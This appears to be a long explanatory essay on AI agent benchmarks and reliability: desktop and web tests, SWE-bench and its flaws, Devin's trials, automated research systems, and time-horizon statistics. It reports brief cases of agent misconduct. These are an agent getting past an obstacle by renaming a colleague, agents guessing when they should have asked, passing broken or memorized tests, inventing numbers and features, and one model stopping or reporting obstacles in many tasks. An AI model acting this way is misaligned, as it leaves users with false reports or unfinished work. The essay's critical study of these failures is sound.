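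Computer science students who hadn't used the programs before completed 72.36% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each. They did about equally well in every category. They completed 73% of the tasks that required several programs, while every agent completed less than 8% of these. Xie and colleagues also gave 100 of the WebArena tasks to people, who completed 88%, ten points more than the graduate students in the original study. A human baseline evidently depends on which people and tasks the researchers choose.

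Anthropic released a computer-use feature in October 2024 and reported that its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone, or 22.0% if it could take more steps. These scores were about two and a half to four times the best screenshot result from April, but still less than a third of the students' score. Claude still had trouble scrolling and dragging, and while Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration, it stopped working on the task and began to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called the feature experimental and error-prone and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

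### The browser forecast and the Rabbit r1

Rahul, the start-up founder, had expected agents to match people on 90% of their browsing by the end of 2024. WebArena is probably the closest test of this, because its tasks come from real browsing habits. An agent that matched people on 90% of the tasks and failed the rest would score at most ten percentage points below them. It would therefore score at least 68% if the graduate students' result is the human baseline, or 78% if the higher baseline is used. ScribeAgent scored 53.0%, well below both.

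The comparison is rough. WebArena doesn't weight tasks by how much time people spend on them, and the browsing habits of a few computer scientists aren't typical. But the test was easier than the real web in some ways, since its sites never changed without warning and visitors never had to prove they were human. The forecast was also about reliable agents, and running each task once doesn't measure reliability.

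The public could try a similar idea with the Rabbit r1, which went on sale in spring 2024 for $199. Rabbit promised that it would operate apps, but at launch it connected to only four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and Midjourney. Reviewers found that it often failed to order a taxi or a meal, and most concluded that the owner's phone did the same things better. Reviews are weaker evidence than a controlled test, and early faults in a cheap gadget don't prove much about the best models of the time. Still, the r1 struggled with the kinds of errand that forecasters had in mind.

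### Were the tests fair?

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argued that benchmarks encouraged developers to build the wrong kind of agent, partly because most ranked agents by accuracy and ignored cost. A developer could raise an agent's rank by having it call the model many more times, even if no customer would pay for such an agent. Their HumanEval results had already shown that a more expensive agent is not necessarily better.

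Kapoor and colleagues also thought that benchmarks rewarded overfitting, or building an agent that does well on the test but not on other tasks of the same kind. Their example was STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, whose developers had written rules for tasks that recur in the benchmark. One rule opened a user's profile on the forum by adding the user's name to the web address. This works only while the site keeps the same address format, and it doesn't help on an unfamiliar site. The researchers proposed reporting cost alongside accuracy and keeping some tasks hidden from developers.

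TheAgentCompany meets the first demand because it reports cost and number of steps. It doesn't fully meet the second, because its tasks are public. If the objection is right, 2024 scores on public tests are more likely to overstate than understate how well agents would do on unfamiliar work.

A score might also be too low. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) re-examined a test of 690 office tasks that they and others had published in 2024. The tasks include scheduling a meeting and updating a customer's record, and the agent works through tools instead of a screen. The best agent in March 2024, based on GPT-4, completed 43%. Many of its failures came from the scaffold, which required the model to write its actions as free text in an exact format. The test also contained errors. For example, in all ten tasks that only asked the agent to send an email, the answer key marked a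 faithful copy of the message as wrong. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on both versions of the test, it scored eight points higher on the corrected one. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, completed 69.0% of the corrected test using modern tool calling.

### Where the same measures stand in 2026

Agents have since become much better at short tasks. Styles and Miller found that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the corrected WorkBench tasks in June 2026. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9%. They treat the improvement as an upper bound, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. A real inbox also holds far more messages than the 500 in the test.

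*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop test, compared with the 72.36% that students completed on the original. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised phone agents likewise have little room to improve on a test of simple tasks in a single app.

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that these high scores overstate what agents can do, because most of the old tasks are short and use only one or two programs. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old ones. In one, the agent must file an expenses claim on an outdated website by following a written guide, matching receipts to emails and bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent should notice an inconsistency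 and ask the user about it.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on this test, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, though it earned more than half the marks on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models compared completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents could usually operate the programs but were bad at keeping track of the whole task. They forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and fixing mistakes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task.

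The table separates full completion from partial credit. It includes a 2025 result from a revised version of the paper on TheAgentCompany and two other workplace tests from 2026.

| Test | Best model | Fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
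| BizAgentBench, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | – |
| AutoBuddy, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 69.8% |

The partial scores aren't comparable because each test calculates them differently. TheAgentCompany reserves half of the score for full completion, while OSWorld 2.0 averages the marks earned on each task. By OSWorld 2.0's method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 34.4% would have been about 45%. The full completion rates aren't directly comparable either, because the tasks differ greatly in length and difficulty. So the drop from 24.0% to 20.6% doesn't mean that agents got worse.

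*BizAgentBench* (2026) defines success more strictly than most tests. The agent must reach the goal, follow the required process and leave protected things alone. An agent that renamed a colleague to get past an obstacle would probably fail even if it finished the task.

In the last test, *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to read an employee's messages, calendar and files, work out which tasks the employee still had to do, and then do them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 94.7% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% but came only seventh overall, because in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted it stopped to ask a question or reported that it couldn't continue. Stopping is the opposite of the guessing in OSWorld 2.0, but it also leaves the work unfinished.

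Updating business records was still the hardest task for the strongest models. The agent had to change the right entries in a system such as sales or finance and leave all the others unchanged. The five best models averaged between 0.45 and 0.56 out of 1 on these tasks, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 on writing documents and messages for colleagues.

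## Could agents produce software and research without help?

On 12 March 2024 Cognition, a start-up of about ten people, announced Devin, which it called the "world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Devin had its own computing environment with a command line, a code editor and a browser. According to Wu, it could build an application and put it online, fix bugs, train other AI models and do paid jobs from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. He also reported that it resolved 13.86% of the problems on a test called SWE-bench, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system.

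### What SWE-bench measures

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A person had already dealt with each issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or refuse. In one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the request was to stop the login code from querying the database when there is no username. The human fix added two lines.

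The test works as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It edits the code, and the grading program saves its edits as a patch.
3. The grading program applies the patch and adds the tests from the human pull request, which the agent hasn't seen.
4. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. Others passed both times and are there to catch damage to existing features. The agent resolves the issue only if every test passes.

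This is much closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval's single functions.

According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 problems, a random quarter of the benchmark, with no human input and a limit of 45 minutes for each. Cognition removed the later history of each project so that Devin couldn't look up the answer, and staff read the successful runs to check that it hadn't found the answer elsewhere. Given the sample size, Devin's score on the full benchmark would probably have been between 11% and 17%.

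The 1.96% score was a weak baseline for comparison. It came from Claude 2, an older model, which wrote its patch from files that a separate search program had selected and couldn't run any code. Devin could run the code, read the error messages and try again. In one successful run, it followed a mistaken suggestion in the issue, got an error and corrected itself. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from this process of testing and revising, which other developers could build too. Three weeks later, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a free scaffold with which GPT-4 resolved about 12% of the problems.

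Devin's failures ranged from near misses to patches that were far from correct. In one problem, it had to add an option to every dataset in a project. It did so for several but missed two files. In another, on the rules for comparing rounded numbers in an algebra program, it edited the wrong class (a self-contained unit of code) and changed only one of the four comparisons.

At a success rate of 14%, about one patch in seven would pass the tests, but a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't know which one, because the hidden tests don't exist until a person has solved the problem and written them. When Cognition gave Devin the tests in advance, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 problems. One of the newly solved problems had been practically impossible without the tests, because it required an error message with specific wording that the issue didn't mention.

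### The dispute over the demonstration video

Cognition published a video of Devin doing a job from Upwork. The client wanted to run existing image-recognition models on a server rented from Amazon and asked for "detailed instructions" on how to do it. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the part of the request about running the models and told it to "figure it out". Devin ran a model and compiled a report of the results, but it never wrote the instructions.

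Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail in April 2024. In one scene Devin appears to find and fix a bug in the client's code, but the bug was in a file that Devin itself had created. Brown did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it, as ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* reports.

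Tangermann, in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown as calling Devin's work "kind of impressive". The lie, in Brown's view, was the company's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work. He seems to be right, since a client is unlikely to pay for something other than what they ordered. But whether or not the advertisement was honest, a single job that Cognition had picked for it couldn't show how often Devin would succeed.

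### What happened when other people used Devin

Better evidence came only after Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024, for $500 a month. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks from their own work and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The table shows the results by type of task.

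| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In its first task, Devin successfully copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet and guided its user through the menus needed to set up access. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. Devin also built a working tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn, which Whitaker directed entirely from his phone. The third result counts as a success only by a looser standard, because the code Devin wrote for a planned chat program was partly wrong and its user just wanted a general idea of how to build one.

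The failures took up far more of the team's time. The team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day on the task and invented features that Railway doesn't have, though the testers counted the result as inconclusive. They also asked Devin to add a check for conflicts between a user's input and a database. A team member worked through its attempts for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

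A bigger problem was that the testers couldn't predict which tasks Devin would succeed at. Tasks that resembled its early successes failed, so there was no kind of task they could rely on it to do. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small that he might as well do them himself.

The trial's tasks may have been harder than average. Several used nbdev and FastHTML, Answer.AI's own programming tools, which probably appear much less often in training data than Django does. But many companies have tools that outsiders don't know, and Husain had less trouble with nbdev and FastHTML in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant that a person can correct as it works. The sample was also small. Even if the tasks had been chosen at random, three successes in 20 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

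An engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed only the simplest and partly completed one other. The company kept its subscription anyway. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) says the most important lesson was to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of the work. A person could help by splitting a complicated function into smaller pieces before Devin tried to test it, which meant the user was again choosing some of the steps.

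Cognition similarly recommended starting with small tasks that users know how to do themselves, according to ITPro. In its *Devin annual performance review 2025*, the company credits Devin with about a third of the commits (saved changes) to its web application, but says human review is still necessary because software can't easily check code quality.

### From 33% to retirement

Cognition had noticed one impossible problem in SWE-bench, and there were many more. OpenAI paid experienced programmers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them, about twice its score on the original benchmark. The model was the same, so the difference came from the choice of problems. Devin's 13.86% therefore isn't comparable with scores on the Verified set.

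Agentless, the scaffold used with GPT-4o, follows a fixed order of stages, as the debugging system LDB does. It finds the relevant code, writes several possible patches, and chooses one, so GPT-4o didn't direct its own work either. In mid-2024, a fixed procedure could repair code at least as well as a system that let the model choose its own steps.

Scores then rose fast. Anthropic reported 49% for its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the test problems caused the slowdown.

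OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue didn't mention. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for unrequested features. For example, one human pull request had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one.

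The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and there could be other flawed ones among the problems that o3 solved. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%, so scores just above 80% were close to the most that a model could get legitimately. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had previously put the error rate at 5 to 10%, but the institute now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

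A model could pass a faulty test if its training data included the answer. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code and fixes can easily end up in training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had introduced that setting around version 4.1.

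To check more widely whether models had been trained on the benchmark's problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each one over as many as 15 turns. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact two-line fix to the Django login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third fix. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

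OpenAI wasn't a neutral party, since Anthropic's models had led the Verified set for most of its history. But OpenAI had created the set, and some of the most damaging evidence came from its own model.

On the public part of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 longer tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must have passed some broken ones, which could happen because some of the tests accepted incomplete work. Faults in these benchmarks can therefore make an agent look worse or better than it is.

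Agents became much better at fixing bugs between 2024 and 2026. The rise from 33% to over 80% is hard to explain by memorization alone, particularly since models from 2024 could also have trained on the same public code. But the final scores are weak evidence of how the best models compare with one another or with a programmer.

### Why passing the tests isn't enough

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer. Tests check how a program behaves in the cases their author thought of, but maintainers also care about whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change. In Answer.AI's trial, for instance, Devin had to combine some examples into a single text file. The result seemed complete at first, but its user then found that Devin had ignored the requested format, added a new software package although the project already used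 a similar one, and set up a testing tool that the project didn't use.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to find out how common this is. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% (±19 percentage points) of a small set of real issues. Researchers then reviewed 15 pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge.

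METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study, had less negative results. It used agents' solutions to problems from the Verified set. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have refused about half of those that passed the tests. Because maintainers can disagree about good code, METR also had them review the original human fixes and adjusted the result for this inconsistency. As a rough guide, an agent that scored 60% on the benchmark would have produced mergeable code for about 30% of the problems.

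The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the code. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. With feedback, many of the rejected patches might have become acceptable. But someone would have had to review each patch, which can use up much of the time an agent saves. The study also covered models only up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

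### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners applied the same idea to research. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu, Lange et al., 2024) described a system that takes a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper for about $15.

A person first supplies a template, which is a small working program for an existing experiment, such as training a miniature language model. The system then goes through four stages:

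1. A language model proposes changes to the experiment, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to check that nobody has tried them.
2. A coding assistant edits the template and runs the experiments. If the program crashes, the assistant receives the error message and tries again. After each experiment it can plan another one based on the results.
3. The model writes the paper section by section from its notes and charts, and searches for other papers to cite.
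4. A second program, based on GPT-4o, reviews the paper and gives it a score like those used at conferences.

The system needs no approval between these stages. But a person chose the topic and built the starting experiment, and the order of the stages is fixed.

Lu and colleagues reported that some of the papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference. That result depends on the accuracy of the automated reviewer that scored them. On past conference submissions with known outcomes, its balanced accuracy was 65%, against 66% for human reviewers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. Random guessing gives 50%.) The automated reviewer was about as accurate as people, but mostly because people judge papers so inconsistently. It also had not been adapted to machine-written papers, which may look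 competent but describe experiments that don't work. Human reviewers normally assume that researchers ran the experiments they describe.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test of the system. Coding errors stopped 42% of the experiments, and some of the others gave flawed or misleading results. The system's novelty check was poor and accepted "micro-batching", a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data, as a new idea. The papers it generated cited a median of five sources, most of them old, and some had missing figures, invented numbers or the placeholder text "Conclusions Here".

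Beel and his colleagues found that a paper cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work. They were impressed that a system could produce a complete manuscript so cheaply, and they thought many reviewers would struggle to tell it from a person's. But if an expert needs several hours to find the faults in a weak paper that cost $15 to write, cheaper papers mostly move the work to reviewers.

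Sakana then built a second version that didn't need the human-written templates. In 2025 it submitted three of that system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. This time the reviewers were human, and they scored one paper high enough for acceptance, though workshops accept a larger share of papers than the conferences that host them. Sakana withdrew the paper as planned.

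### Agents against experts on research engineering

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) at METR set tasks with a numerical score, which avoided the problem of judging papers. *RE-Bench*, published in November 2024, has seven tasks in research engineering, the practical side of machine-learning research. One is to make a program for a graphics processor run as fast as possible, and another is to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong solution the task's designers had prepared.

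The human baseline was unusually good for a test of agents. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, who had the same tools and computers as the agents. The experts made some progress in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the prepared solution in 24%.

With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

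The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, from which METR took the best result. For the experts, this meant four attempts of eight hours. An agent could split the same time into dozens of short attempts, and agents often did better that way than in one long run.

Speed explains most of the agents' early lead. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, who needed much of the first two hours to read the code and understand the problem. Some of the agents' solutions were also excellent, and one agent wrote a faster program for the graphics processor than any of the experts did.

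The reversal has to do with how each side used the additional time. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in one attempt, its chance of finding at least one in *k* separate attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 34% for four attempts and 81% for sixteen. But if a task requires building on what earlier attempts found, and each attempt starts from nothing, the chance can stay near zero however many attempts the agent makes. During the eight hours, the experts learned from their failures and changed their approach, while agents were more likely to hold on to a false assumption or keep making small adjustments to a weak solution.

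This method also suits agents because they can check their score as often as they like and keep the best attempt. Most research has no such score. METR later used the RE-Bench tasks in its work on time horizons, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete.

### Research agents in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, a large improvement on The AI Scientist, which had two fifths of its experiments stopped by coding errors. But the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's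 GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But their judgement is probably a better test of research than an automated reviewer's, because they had worked on the same problem and knew what a convincing answer would need.

OpenAI gave a more favourable account in September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

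The same announcement gives some idea of how much direction the intern needs. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length on their own.

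## Why is an agent that usually succeeds still unreliable?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most long tasks. The simplest model of this assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps don't affect one another, and that one failed step ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

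The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested on TheAgentCompany in 2024 fully completed 24% of its tasks and took about 29 steps per task. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and each step has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then p²⁹ = 0.24 and p ≈ 0.952. To complete 90% of the tasks, the agent would need p ≈ 0.9964, which means cutting its errors from 4.8 per hundred steps to 0.36, about a thirteenth as many.

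| Steps that succeed | 10-step tasks completed | 29-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 61% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 75% | 37% |
| 99.64% | 96% | 90% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The formula also gives a reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to find the length of task that an agent completes with probability *s*, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. If *s* is 50%, raising *p*, the success rate per step, from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138, though the same improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps.

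### What the simple model leaves out

The 95.2% is an estimate based on the average number of steps across tasks of very different lengths, and all three assumptions behind it are wrong to some extent.

An agent can notice a mistake and undo it. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, its rate of unrepaired errors per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that makes 4.8 errors per hundred steps could therefore complete 90% of 29-step tasks by repairing about 92% of its errors.

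Whether an agent can repair its mistakes depends a lot on the task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes between commands that fail with an error message, which an agent can recover from, and silent failures, in which the action appears to succeed and the error spreads to later steps. The agent that booked Lisbon for the wrong week failed silently. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The newer models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

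Earlier errors also affect later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

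To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Using larger models didn't help, but reasoning models were as accurate with a history full of errors as with a correct one. Most agents in 2024 didn't run on reasoning models, so *p* probably fell as their tasks went on.

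Errors can also cluster by task. At 4.8 errors per hundred steps, a 29-step task contains 1.4 errors on average. If the errors are spread at random, 24% of tasks contain none, but if they all occur in a quarter of the tasks, the other 75% contain none. An agent's average accuracy per step therefore doesn't determine how many tasks it completes.

Finally, some steps matter far more than others. If 28 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 25% of the time, the agent again completes about 24% of its tasks. Making the 28 routine steps perfect would raise this only to 25%. Payment is often the step that matters. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes one run of an airline-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.1 bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment.

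### Time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by the time skilled people need to complete it, instead of by steps. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve falls to 50%. The agent may take much less time than a person.

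Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, as Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Horizons were doubling about every seven months, so the best models of late 2024 probably had horizons a little under 50 minutes at 50%. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 50% horizon was about five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. METR's chart for May 2026 lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50%, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

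There is only weak evidence that agents have learned to do longer tasks without becoming more reliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Across earlier models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at almost the same rate.

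METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable ways of analysing the data mostly lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones, which would narrow the gap between them. The choice of tasks probably matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this moved Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR also used only tasks that a program can score and that don't involve other agents, so horizons for ordinary office work could be quite different.

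### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord noticed that METR's results roughly fit a version of pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a person. The agent's 50% horizon then works like a half-life, so its chance of completing a task twice that long is 25%. Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because they were better at correcting themselves.

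Hamilton (2026) challenged this with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, and λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant rate was probably wrong. The difference between a constant and a falling rate matters most for high success rates, as the table shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

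| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The three-second figure is uncertain. According to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, and the data are not enough to show which is right. Much useful work requires a success rate of at least 99%, and nobody really knows how long a task an agent can complete that reliably.

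Hamilton's result has a further problem. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling failure rate like this can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. It completes 73% of half-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate based on the first figure would predict only 8% for the second. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

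*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the chain of steps altogether. It treats a task's length as a measure of difficulty, much like a chess player's rating, and its proposer thinks this explains the data about as well as the chain does.

Zhao cites an earlier finding that when METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR's agents were therefore fairly consistent on any one task, even when how long a task took people was a poor guide to whether the agents would complete it. Zhao's own estimates suggest that the risk of failure may even rise during a task, but they depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

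### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can each complete half of their tasks on average but differ in consistency. One always completes the same half and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Two measures distinguish them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, both averaged over tasks.

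| | One attempt | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Completes every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Which kind of agent is better depends on whether anyone can check the result. A programmer with a good set of tests might prefer an agent that succeeds at any task only some of the time, because it can keep trying until the tests pass. RE-Bench rewarded this approach. A customer who asks for a refund usually gets one attempt, and the company can't tell from the agent's reply whether that attempt succeeded. An agent that consistently succeeds at the same half of the work is more useful here, since its owner can learn which half to give it.

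Researchers can estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 28 ÷ 45, or 62%. Pass@2 is 98%, because only one of the 45 pairs contains two failures.

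### Customer service on τ-bench

In June 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of such agents. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or bookings. GPT-4 plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see.

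In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the agent returned the bottle, changed nothing else in the database and told her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The conversation can take any course, because the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database.

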